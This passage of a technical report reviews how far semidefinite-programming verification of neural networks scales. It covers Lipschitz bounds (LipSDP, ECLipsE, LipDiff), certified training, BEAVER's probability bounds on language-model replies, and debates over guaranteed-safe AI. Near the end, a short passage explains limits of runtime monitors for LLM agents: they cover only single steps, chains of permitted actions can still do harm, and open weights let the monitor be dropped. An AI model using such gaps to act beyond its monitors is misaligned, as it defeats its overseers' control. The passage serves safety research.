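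As with reachable sets, the number of pieces grows with the dimension. On a plain grid, each halving of the distance to the target adds 4ⁿ − 2ⁿ pieces for n states: 2 for one state, 12 for two, about 4,000 for six and about 17 million for twelve. Good linear bounds allow much larger pieces, but the number still grows with the dimension. Linear bounds with splitting can prove regions of almost any shape when there are only a few states. With many states, the quadratic certificate still needs no splitting, but the ellipsoid it proves may be a tiny part of the true region.

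Another reason region sizes from different studies are hard to compare is that they depend on the actuator limits and the controller as much as on the proof. A team that trains its controller together with the Lyapunov function can choose a controller whose true region is large and easy to certify. The same problem affected classifiers trained against a particular bound. A fair test would use the same system, actuator limits and controller for every method, and the tightest available neuron ranges for the quadratic method. It would also report the simulated region of attraction for comparison with each proven region.

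## Why the semidefinite program stops growing, and how far its cost has been cut

A stability proof for a small controller needs a matrix of about 70 rows, while a convolutional image classifier can need one with more than 20,000. In 2026, Chiu and colleagues still described full semidefinite programs as requiring too much computation to be practical above about 10,000 neurons. Bound propagation handles networks hundreds of times larger. Better solvers could remove the limit unless it comes from the relaxation itself, in which case larger networks will always need a weaker method.

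### What one solver step costs

The standard solver for a semidefinite program is an interior-point method. It adjusts all the multipliers together and keeps the S-procedure matrix positive definite while it lowers the bound. Every step requires a linear system with one row per multiplier, which describes how a change in one multiplier affects the room left for the others. For an N × N matrix and m multipliers, a step works as follows:

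1. For each multiplier, multiply its constraint matrix by two N × N matrices. This takes about N³ operations per multiplier, or mN³ in total.
2. Combine each result entry by entry with every constraint matrix to fill the linear system. There are m² combinations of N² operations each, or m²N².
3. Solve the system, which takes about m³ operations. Storing it takes m² numbers.

If a network has 1,000 neurons and the program couples every pair, there are 499,500 multipliers. At 8 bytes per number, the linear system fills about 2 terabytes. One step takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about four days on a machine that does a trillion operations per second. A solver needs dozens of steps. With one multiplier per neuron, the system fits in 8 megabytes and a step takes about two seconds.

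Dropping the pairs therefore solves the memory problem, but the matrix still has a row for every neuron. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) reports solve times for LipSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds a network's Lipschitz constant. The table gives these times in seconds for networks with one hidden layer.

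| Hidden neurons | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplier per neuron | 5.2 | 27.9 | 200.9 | 734.6 |
| One multiplier for the whole layer | 2.9 | 17.9 | 146.1 | 473.3 |

Using one multiplier instead of 3,000 saves only about a third of the time, so most of the work at this size is on the matrix. Between 2,000 and 3,000 neurons, the time with one multiplier per neuron grows roughly as N^3.2, more slowly than the N^4 of the general formula, probably because each neuron's constraint matrix has rank two and a solver can exploit that. At the same rate, 10,000 neurons would take about ten hours and 100,000 nearly two years.

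Some reported failures have other causes. *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that LipSDP ran out of memory on a server with 528 GB, for a digit classifier whose matrix has 4,021 rows. That matrix takes about 130 MB, and the linear system for one multiplier per neuron is no larger. The 2019 tests handled 3,000 neurons with the same solver, MOSEK, on a computer with 16 GB. The 2024 failure probably came from the way the modelling software set up the problem, so it is weak evidence about the method.

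### Bound propagation is cubic too

Bound propagation has cubic complexity too, although papers often explain the gap by the cubic complexity of semidefinite programming. In a network with L hidden layers of n neurons each, the verifier finds the ranges of one layer's neurons by running n backward passes at once, so their coefficients form an n × n matrix. It multiplies this matrix by the weight matrix of each earlier layer, which takes n³ operations per product and about L²n³/2 over all layers.

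The operation count for bound propagation is cubic in the width of one layer, whereas the semidefinite matrix has Ln rows. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, bound propagation needs about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations to compute all the ranges. Factorising the semidefinite matrix once takes on the order of 10¹², and a full solver step takes 10¹⁶ by the general formula. The solver repeats this step dozens of times, usually in double precision on a CPU, while bound propagation consists of matrix products that a GPU can compute at close to its top speed.

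In tests by Fazlyab and colleagues, DeepSDP's running time grew roughly as the depth to the power 3.3 between two and five hidden layers. The time for bound propagation grows only as the square of the depth, even when it includes computing all the ranges. A semidefinite verifier usually has to compute those ranges too.

### The Lipschitz program

The Lipschitz constant is the best-measured case because researchers have been trying to speed up essentially the same program since 2019. LipSDP compares two runs of one network. Let Δx be the difference between the inputs and, for each neuron, let Δz and Δy be the differences between its inputs and outputs. A ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1, so

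Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0.

LipSDP looks for the smallest L² and for nonnegative multipliers τᵢ such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² − Σ τᵢ Δyᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0

for all values of Δx and Δy. Biases and neuron ranges do not appear, so one program covers every input. Dividing an image's margin over the nearest wrong class by √2·L gives a certified Euclidean radius for that image, and the program has to run only once per network.

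The baseline is again the product of the spectral norms. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(2x₁) + 2ReLU(x₂).

The two weight matrices have norms 2 and √5, so the product is 4.47. The steepest slope of f is (2, 2), so the true constant is 2√2 ≈ 2.83. LipSDP finds this value with multipliers 4 and 16, because

8‖Δx‖² − (Δf)² = 4Δy₁(2Δx₁ − Δy₁) + 16Δy₂(Δx₂ − Δy₂) + 8(Δx₁ − Δy₁/2)² + 8(Δx₂ − Δy₂)² + (Δy₁ − 2Δy₂)².

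Every term on the right is nonnegative. With a single multiplier for the whole layer, the best bound is 3.42. The norm product is loose here because it assumes that the input direction the first matrix stretches most is also the one the second stretches most. Separate multipliers let the program weight the two neurons differently.

### A correction that also removed the largest cost

The 2019 paper had a third variant, with a multiplier for every pair of neurons, which was supposed to be the most accurate. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that its results can be wrong. Their counterexample has one input and two tanh neurons:

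f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

On the interval from −π/2 to π/2, this function stays within 0.09 of a cosine, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. The pair multiplier still certifies any positive Lipschitz constant, however small.

When x changes, the inputs of both neurons change by the same amount, so the pair constraint requires their outputs to change by the same amount too. The output f, which is the difference between the two, would then never change. But f does change, because the neurons have different biases and sit on parts of the tanh curve with different slopes. DeepSDP's pair constraints are unaffected because they relate neurons within a single run.

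The theorem still holds with one multiplier per neuron, and later work uses that version. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), for example, restricts the multipliers in this way to avoid the counterexample. The correction also means that Lipschitz estimation no longer involves the 2-terabyte linear system, because the multipliers that would have filled it aren't valid. It casts doubt on a 2019 result in which Fazlyab and colleagues reported that their tightest relaxation almost matched a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, since a relaxation with invalid constraints can underestimate that constant.

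That lower bound, the norm of the product of all weight matrices, can exceed the network's Lipschitz constant when no input turns every neuron on. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2. LipSDP also returns 2, because its constraints allow both neurons to be on at once. A better solver cannot lower LipSDP's bound, because the looseness comes from these constraints.

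### Cutting the network or the matrix into pieces

The easiest way to handle a deep network is to cut it into short sections, solve a program for each and multiply the resulting bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues used sections of five layers with 100 neurons per layer. A network with 500 layers and 50,000 neurons took about 12 minutes with one multiplier per neuron and under 4 minutes with one per layer. The time grows roughly in proportion to depth, but multiplying the bounds means assuming that the worst directions of neighbouring sections line up, as the norm product does at every layer.

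Chordal decomposition instead writes the large matrix as a sum of small positive semidefinite matrices, each covering two neighbouring layers, without losing accuracy. It is otherwise similar to the layer-based program of Batten and colleagues. Newton and Papachristodoulou applied the idea to network verification in 2021. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) applies it to LipSDP and reports no loss of accuracy, with the largest time savings on deep networks.

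The savings depend on depth, as a count of the unknowns shows. With 100 inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, the decomposition replaces a single matrix of 1,100 rows with ten matrices of 200 rows. Neighbouring matrices share a layer, and the solver must choose how to divide that layer's 100 × 100 block between them. This adds 5,050 unknowns for each of the nine shared layers, or about 45,000 in all, compared with 1,000 multipliers. With 1,000 neurons per layer, one shared block alone would add 500,500 unknowns, as many as coupling every pair of 1,000 neurons. That brings back the 2-terabyte system unless the solver avoids forming it. Wang and colleagues note that the chordal methods still could not handle practical networks for CIFAR-10.

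Xue and colleagues also describe an adjustable sparsity parameter that tightens the estimate with little extra computation. The tighter settings don't count as progress, however, because they rely on coupling neurons, and Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) point out in *ECLipsE* that only the setting without coupling gives a valid Lipschitz bound.

### One layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani avoid the shared blocks by eliminating one layer after another. Their method passes an ellipsoid forward through the network. After each layer it keeps a positive definite matrix M for which

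‖Δx‖² ≥ ΔyᵀMΔy,

where Δy is the change in that layer's activations. The calculation starts with M equal to the identity and repeats three steps:

1. Compute F = WM⁻¹Wᵀ, where W is the next weight matrix.
2. Choose the layer's multipliers and put them in a diagonal matrix Λ.
3. Set the new M to Λ − ¼ΛFΛ, which has to be positive definite.

At the output layer, L² is the largest eigenvalue of F. For given multipliers, these small conditions are equivalent to the full matrix inequality. The loss comes from step 2, because the method fixes each layer's multipliers before taking all the later layers into account. Xu and Sivaranjani call this loss unavoidable but minor.

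ECLipsE chooses the multipliers by solving a small semidefinite program for each layer, which takes the next weight matrix into account. ECLipsE-Fast uses a single multiplier, 2/σ, for the whole layer, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of F. This formula replaces the solver, much as SDP-CROWN's formula does inside bound propagation.

For the two-neuron function above, ECLipsE gives the exact value, 2.83, and ECLipsE-Fast gives 3.63, compared with 4.47 for the norm product. ECLipsE-Fast uses the multiplier 2/σ, so every eigenvalue of the new M lies between 1/σ and 2/σ. Its bound is therefore never worse than the norm product, and each hidden layer can improve on the norm product by a factor of at most √2. Over 50 hidden layers, the improvement could reach a factor of millions, though most networks will gain less.

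For L layers of n neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani give running times of order L⁴n⁴ for LipSDP, Ln⁴ for ECLipsE and Ln³ for ECLipsE-Fast. In tests on random networks with 80 neurons per layer and a limit of 15 minutes, LipSDP failed at 30 layers with one multiplier per neuron and at 50 layers with one per layer. ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast handled every depth up to 100 layers, and their running times grew in proportion to depth. Their bounds were close to those of the corresponding LipSDP variants at the depths where those variants finished.

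ECLipsE is still limited by width, because its programs grow with the size of the layers. With a 30-minute limit, it failed on a network with 50 layers of 300 neurons. ECLipsE-Fast finished 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in 15.6 seconds. That network has 50,000 neurons, as many as the 500-layer network that took 12 minutes in 2019, but its layers are much wider. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) had stated shortly before that no acceleration method worked for networks that were both deep and wide.

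These results come mostly from networks with random weights. The only trained networks tested classify digits and have three layers and 100 to 400 neurons. All the semidefinite methods gave similar bounds on them, so the tests do not show how much tightness the layer-by-layer choice loses on a deep trained network.

### Keeping the full matrix

LipDiff, by Wang and colleagues, keeps the whole matrix but replaces the interior-point solver. Like the first-order solver for image classifiers, it turns the matrix condition into a penalty on the largest eigenvalue and lowers the penalized objective by gradient steps. The table gives bounds on the Lipschitz constant of one output of each network, with times in brackets. LipSDP ran on a CPU and LipDiff on a GPU.

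| Network | Matrix rows | Norm product | LipSDP | LipDiff | LipDiff, exact eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer | 1,041 | 9.31 | 4.82 (55 s) | 4.90 (29 s) | 4.86 (19 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 4,021 | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 (179 s) | 13.08 (559 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 22,529 | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 (46 min) | 18.52 (10 h, stopped) |

The semidefinite bounds are between 40% and 60% of the norm product. On the smallest network, where a comparison is possible, LipDiff almost matches LipSDP's value. The CIFAR-10 network has well over 10,000 neurons, the supposed limit, and its bound took less than an hour to compute.

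Two refinements in LipDiff account for much of this. Because the matrix is mostly zeros, LipDiff never multiplies by the full matrix, which cut the time on CIFAR-10 from seven hours to 46 minutes. It also starts from multipliers that reproduce the norm product exactly. Starting from random multipliers instead gave a CIFAR-10 bound of 1,732, about 50 times the norm product.

Memory is the next obstacle. LipDiff used 118 MB, 2.6 GB and 60 GB on the three networks, so its memory use grows roughly with the square of the number of rows. At that rate, 100,000 rows would need more than a terabyte. Wang and colleagues had to split AlexNet, an early large image-recognition network, into a feature extractor and a classifier and multiply their bounds. The result was still 73% below the norm product.

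Xu and Sivaranjani report that in the ECLipsE tests, LipDiff's bounds were 10 to 100 times the norm product on moderately deep random networks and 10⁴ to 10⁶ times the norm product at 50 layers. This contradicts the claim by Wang and colleagues that LipDiff's estimate is always at least as good as the norm product, unless rounding errors caused the large bounds.

### When the solver's answer is slightly wrong

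A solver works in finite precision, so the matrix it returns may have a smallest eigenvalue of −10⁻⁸ instead of zero. Strictly speaking, such a matrix proves nothing. The proof can often be repaired, because a change in the input can only produce a limited change in each layer's activations. If the smallest eigenvalue is −δ, a valid bound is

L² + δ(1 + p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²),

where k is the number of hidden layers and pⱼ is the product of the norms of the first j weight matrices.

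The repair loosens the bound little for shallow networks but can loosen it a lot for deep ones. If every weight matrix has norm 2 and δ is 10⁻⁸, the repair adds about 0.00001 to L² for five hidden layers and about 10²² for fifty. With fifty layers, the squared norm product is about 5 × 10³⁰, so the repair barely changes a bound that is only slightly smaller than the norm product. If the bound is more than about 17,000 times smaller than the norm product, the repair more than doubles L².

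LipDiff multiplies the largest eigenvalue by a penalty that grows with depth in the same way. This eigenvalue should be exactly zero at the starting point, but a small positive rounding error multiplied by a very large penalty could produce the large bounds that Xu and Sivaranjani saw. Neither group tests this explanation.

A bound can also look better than it is if the largest eigenvalue is underestimated. LipDiff's usual gradient steps carry this risk because they use the Lanczos method, which estimates the eigenvalue from a small submatrix and can only underestimate it. Wang and colleagues accept some loss of precision during the search and keep the full matrix in memory to compute the eigenvalue exactly, apart from rounding error. This is one reason LipDiff uses so much memory. A strict proof also needs a margin for the rounding error.

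ECLipsE-Fast is safer in this respect. It inverts one matrix per layer, and rounding errors stay small because the eigenvalues of M differ by at most a factor of two. Any multiplier below 4/σ gives a valid M, so an inaccurate σ in the hidden layers only loosens the bound. The last eigenvalue still needs a guaranteed upper limit.

### Against the norm product and bound propagation

The norm product remains by far the fastest method, taking 0.13 seconds on the smallest of Wang and colleagues' networks and 98 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that methods based on LipSDP are in general still much less scalable than the norm product, even with the decompositions and first-order solvers. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes semidefinite programming as a leading efficient method for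 Lipschitz verification. The two statements are compatible if "efficient" means accurate for the time spent.

LipSDP's small gain over the norm product on the networks of Chiu and colleagues showed that a tighter Lipschitz bound adds few proofs if it ignores neuron ranges. Bound propagation can also estimate Lipschitz constants, and it uses the ranges. The slope of a ReLU network is a product of its weight matrices and a factor of 0 or 1 for each neuron, depending on whether the neuron is off or on. Over a small input region, most neurons are stable and their factors are known, so the verifier only has to bound the effect of the others. For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on inputs from 1 to 2, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, and the bound is exactly 1, compared with LipSDP's 2. On inputs from −1 to 1, both neurons are unstable and the simple bound is again 2, but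 splitting at zero reduces it to 1.

Shi and colleagues published such a method in 2022. Xu and Sivaranjani cite it but do not use it as a baseline, and Wang and colleagues do not compare with it either. The two kinds of method also compute different quantities, since a local constant holds only near one input and must be recalculated for the next. These experiments therefore do not rank the two kinds of method.

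Semidefinite methods have since adopted local ranges. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) narrows each neuron's slope limits to what the input region allows and keeps the layer-by-layer structure. It offers small semidefinite programs, a reduced version with one multiplier per layer, and a closed form. It also proves that each of these choices always has a solution at the next layer, so the calculation can always be completed. A fair comparison with bound propagation on the same regions would now be possible.

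### Layers that do not fit the program

LipSDP and ECLipsE both treat a convolution as an ordinary weight matrix with one row per output pixel and channel, which is valid but wasteful because the matrix is huge and repeats the same few numbers. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, instead describe a convolution as a dynamical system that moves across the image. They combine this with a layer-by-layer recursion similar to ECLipsE's, also cover pooling and state-space layers, and test on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Residual connections are harder for the recursion because a layer's output also feeds a later layer, so the semidefinite program's matrix no longer links only neighbouring layers. Xu and Sivaranjani leave them to future work.

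Attention, the central layer type in language models, causes a more basic problem. It computes scores by multiplying parts of the input with each other, then multiplies the resulting weights by values, and neither product has a slope that stays between fixed limits. The softmax function, which turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, does satisfy a quadratic constraint, which the 2019 paper gives as an example.

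Take two tokens with values x and x + d, and let the first one attend to both, with each score equal to the product of the first token's value and the value it looks at. The output is

x + d·s(xd),

where s is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and has slope ¼ at zero. If both tokens shift together, the output at x = 0 changes at a rate of 1 + d²/4. The rate is 26 for d = 10 and 2,501 for d = 100. It has no upper limit, so this layer has no global Lipschitz constant, and no solver can find one. A certificate for it has to limit the size of the inputs, and its matrix then needs constraints for products of activations as well as for single neurons.

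## What this implies for verifying larger learned systems

The largest network in the previous sections on which semidefinite bounds helped to prove robustness has about 65,000 neurons and 2.5 million parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 400,000 times as many. Most developers of the strongest closed models do not publish the models' sizes. Researchers have proved properties of networks with billions of parameters, but they did so by restricting the network's design or fixing its input, without relaxing individual neurons.

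### The largest certified networks

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built image classifiers with up to two billion parameters whose answers provably do not change under small Euclidean perturbations. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, bounded the probability that language models with 4 to 70 billion parameters give an acceptable reply to a given prompt. Robustness proofs for transformers, the attention-based networks behind language models, cover only far smaller examples, such as the attention models in *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026), which classify digits and other small images. The table compares these results with two from earlier sections.

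| Network | Size | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, language model | 70 billion parameters | Whether at least 90% of replies to one prompt are non-toxic, up to 32 tokens | 280 of 300 prompts decided, 279 of them "no" |
| LipNeXt, image classifier | 2 billion parameters | Same label within Euclidean radius 36/255 | 41.2% of ImageNet test images |
| Image generators, 2025 contest | Up to 68 million parameters | Output property over five input dimensions | All problems solved |
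| ConvLarge, semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation | 2.5 million parameters | Same label within Euclidean radius 8/255 | 70.5% of 200 CIFAR-10 images |
| Digit classifier with attention | 16 tokens | Same label when each pixel changes by up to 0.02 | 12.9% of correctly classified digits |

LipNeXt can be certified without a verifier in the usual sense. Each block multiplies by orthogonal matrices (which preserve lengths), shifts some features to neighbouring image patches, and takes the absolute value of others. None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1 at any depth, and a single run of the network gives a certified radius. The norm product, which was loose on ordinary networks, is close to tight here.

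The design has substantial drawbacks. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which means the convolution can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. They avoid attention because it has no simple Lipschitz bound. The certified Euclidean radius of 36/255 is also small. On a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, it allows all colour values to change together by only about a tenth of a grey level.

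Rounding adds a small uncertainty to the certified radii. Hu and colleagues train in 16-bit arithmetic and restore orthogonality once per epoch. A network of 32 blocks multiplies by an orthogonal matrix 96 times. If each multiplication stretched some direction by one part in a thousand, the true Lipschitz constant could reach 1.10, and the certified radii would be up to 10% too large.

BEAVER keeps the network unchanged and fixes the prompt. The network then computes exact next-token probabilities, apart from rounding, so there is nothing to relax. The uncertainty lies in which reply the model will produce, and BEAVER searches through the replies:

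1. Start with the empty reply, which has probability 1.
2. Take the most probable unresolved reply. If it is unfinished, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token.
3. If the reply is complete, apply an automatic check, such as a toxicity classifier, and record its probability as passing or failing.
4. The total passing probability is a lower bound on the chance of an acceptable reply, and 1 minus the total failing probability is an upper bound.

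Suppose that complete replies with a total probability of 0.30 have passed and others with a total of 0.24 have failed. The true chance of an acceptable reply then lies between 0.30 and 0.76. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this chance is below 0.9, so this prompt is already proved risky. A prompt can be proved risky once the failing replies total just over 0.10, but it can be proved safe only once the passing replies total 0.90. Across five models with 300 toxicity prompts each, BEAVER proved 969 cases risky and 218 safe, and left 313 undecided. The prompts included instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these shares do not describe ordinary use.

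The search grows exponentially with the length of the reply, much as branch-and-bound does with the number of unstable neurons. Wadhwa and colleagues leave replies with a probability of 0.001 or less unresolved. If a model always had two equally likely next tokens and never stopped before the tenth, BEAVER would run it 1,023 times, reach that limit at ten tokens, and still have bounds of 0 and 1. Real models concentrate their probability on fewer replies, which is why the method works, but the experiments stop at 32 tokens. Each proof also covers only one prompt. For a distribution of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues give statistical confidence intervals instead.

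### Attention under perturbed inputs

Proofs that cover a whole set of inputs, like those in the earlier sections, are much harder for attention. A verifier often has only a separate range for each attention score. Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that the weighted sum over such ranges is smallest when the tokens with the smallest coefficients have scores at the upper ends of their ranges and the rest have scores at the lower ends. With K tokens, the verifier therefore needs to check only K + 1 cases instead of 2ᴷ.

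The resulting bound is the tightest that separate score ranges allow, but it can still be loose. For example, if two tokens have values 0 and 1 and both scores lie between −1 and 1, the smallest possible weighted average is 0.12, reached when the first score is 1 and the second is −1. If the two scores are always equal, however, the true average is 0.5. Triangle relaxations lose the coupling between ReLUs in the same way. Quadratic constraints could in principle capture this coupling, but these experiments do not include a semidefinite method.

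The new bound gives large measured gains, but the certified share remains low on ten-class digits. At a pixel-wise perturbation of 0.02, the bound raises the share from 3.3% to 12.9%. At 0.03, the share is 1.2%, compared with 77.8% when the model only has to tell 0 from 1.

On synthetic attention problems, the certified share falls from 18% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more. Most of this fall probably comes from shrinking margins rather than a looser bound. The average margin under the best attack drops from 0.25 with 4 tokens to 0.01 with 128, while the gap between the attack and the bound grows only from 0.46 to 0.54.

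### Training networks that are easy to certify

One response to these limits is to change the network instead of the verifier. Hu and colleagues favor this approach for Lipschitz-bounded networks, which they argue benefit from scale as ordinary networks do. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, recommend training networks that can be verified with little compute, instead of giving verifiers ever longer time limits.

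The table shows that the largest LipNeXt networks have lower ordinary accuracy than standard networks. The ordinary accuracies for the CIFAR datasets come from *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust classifiers with standard ones. The ImageNet reference is ResNet-50, a 2015 network with about 25 million parameters.

| Dataset, Euclidean radius | Ordinary network | LipNeXt, clean images | LipNeXt, certified |
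|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 99.4 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 92.1 | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | about 76 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet, 1 | about 76 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The loss in accuracy is about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 28 points on CIFAR-100. Training data may explain part of it, since the best ordinary CIFAR networks usually start from weights trained on far larger image collections. LipNeXt trained on extra synthetic images for the two CIFAR datasets but not for ImageNet. Even so, a two-billion-parameter network that classifies 57% of ImageNet images correctly is much less useful than a network from 2015 with about 1% of its parameters.

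Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even without a certificate, so certification does not cause all of the accuracy loss in certified networks. In *VanillaBench*, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers have clean accuracy 4.8 to 7.8 points lower than ordinary networks of the same architecture, at a pixel-wise perturbation of 8/255.

For pixel-wise perturbations, most certified training uses interval arithmetic. The training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary error and the worst error that the intervals allow. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the best networks across many weightings at once. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they kept any network with at least 40% clean and 25% certified accuracy, which shows how low the field's expectations are at that size. They conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled and that the oldest interval method is still among the best there.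 Many published results are also too high, because researchers tuned their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images, every trade-off curve between clean and certified accuracy got worse.

Their results also suggest that someone who can train the network with interval arithmetic gains little from a tighter verifier, but has to accept lower accuracy. Interval arithmetic is much looser than bound propagation, yet training with it gives the best certified networks. Training probably adjusts the weights until the loose bound becomes fairly tight, as it did for the earlier digit classifiers trained against linear bounds. Cutting the limit for α,β-CROWN from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the best trade-off curves on CIFAR-10 unchanged and reduced the total verification time for one training method from 1,311 hours to 208.

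Wadhwa and colleagues reject this approach for language models because it can significantly reduce their capabilities. None of the certified-training results above includes a language model, so the size of this reduction is unknown.

### Proofs around a large unverified system

A second approach leaves the large network unverified and proves something about a small component that controls what it can do. Suppose that a large network proposes accelerations for a vehicle driving towards a wall. The vehicle is d metres from the wall, moves at speed v and can brake at a rate b, so it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. A small program checks every proposal:

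1. Compute the distance and speed after one time step under the proposed acceleration.
2. If the vehicle could still stop before the wall from there, carry out the proposal.
3. Otherwise brake fully.

While the vehicle brakes, its stopping distance and its distance to the wall decrease by the same amount, so it can always stop in time. This proof does not depend on the size of the proposing network.

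The proof assumes that the braking rate is right, that distance and speed are measured correctly, and that the wall stays still. At 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop. On a wet road with half the braking rate it needs 20 metres, so if it starts braking 10 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at about 7 metres per second.

Robots already use more elaborate versions. Shen and Chou's planner uses certified reachable sets to choose a robot's actions, and its proof covers neural models of the robot's surroundings as well as controllers. Shen and Chou represent sensing errors, modelling errors and outside disturbances by one box of possible starting states. They assume that the equations of motion are available, from physics or as a learned model. When the robot pushes an object and the model is learned, the certified set contains everything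 the model predicts from that box, but it contains the object's real motion only if the model's errors are small enough for the box to cover their effect.

The computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 is a deployed example with the same limit. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to prove that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. Andrew Dickson points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software and adds that about half of all missions have failed. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

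For language models that take actions, such as placing orders or running code, the equivalent component is a monitor that checks each action before execution. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that runtime monitoring is the only verification approach with demonstrated production use, and that its guarantees cover one or a few steps. The survey also describes a test in which blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. A sequence of permitted actions can still do harm, and a blocked action can leave a task half done. In the vehicle example, full braking is always a safe fallback, but an agent that has charged a customer and cannot ship the goods may have no safe fallback.

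Wadhwa and colleagues also object that anyone who has the weights of an open model can run it without the monitor, so the proof protects only systems whose operator keeps the monitor in place.

### Stating the property and modelling the world

Other critics think the choice between relaxations matters little because the hard part is stating the property and describing the world in which it should hold, which must be done before computing any bound. The dispute centres on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors. Dalrymple also co-wrote the study of semidefinite bounds on nested spheres. The 2024 paper defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification with respect to the model. The bounds compared in this report are part of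 the verifier.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. He gives the example of proving a DNA sequence harmless. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We would also lack the data. A multi-year project at Google mapped about one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes, which implies over a billion terabytes for a whole brain. Dickson also argues that proofs about physical systems would be so valuable that, if they were practical, companies would already sell drones and cars with them. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations of behaviour over short periods.

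In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, Hatfield-Dodds likewise calls the modelling that such proposals need "wildly past the state of the art". He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but does not think this can replace work on the safety of general AI systems.

A reply under Dickson's essay accepts some of his criticism of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who made stronger claims in a separate paper, but objects that he treats the proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues as the same thing. Simulating a human body would show whether any given DNA sequence is harmful, but the proposals concern narrower properties, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. The definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also does not require a complete model of the world, only one that covers the effects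 relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimates them.

Such a model is a relaxation of the world, and like a relaxation of a network, it can be too loose to be useful. If a vehicle program always assumes the wet-road braking rate, it is safe on both wet and dry roads but must start braking twice as far from the wall as a dry road requires. If the model also allows for ice, a failed sensor and a moving wall, the program may never let the vehicle move. Showing that the assumed braking rate is low enough also requires observation, whereas the triangle relaxation of a ReLU can be proved to contain the whole graph.

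The narrower properties are feasible to prove because they leave out part of the danger. For example, a synthesiser that cannot make any listed pathogen might still make a new one. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether the narrow properties would be worth having, and less about what a proof can do. A lock on a synthesiser or a chip seems useful even if it stops only known threats, but it is not the guarantee against all major AI risks that Dickson criticises.

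Dickson also predicted that advances in AI would come too late to help with formal verification. Language models have since become much better at writing machine-checked proofs, so his prediction now looks weak for proofs, but the evidence still supports it for specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that automatically translating ordinary language into formal specifications usually produces valid syntax but often the wrong meaning. A verifier would then prove the wrong property, and the proof could create false confidence.

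The guarantees in BEAVER depend heavily on the checks that define a violation. Its toxicity proofs treat a reply as toxic only if a particular classifier gives it a score of at least 0.5, and its code proofs treat code as insecure only if it matches a listed pattern. Every bound counts a harmful reply as acceptable if the classifier misses it. Wadhwa and colleagues respond that ordinary tests rely on the same checks.

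### What the measured scaling supports

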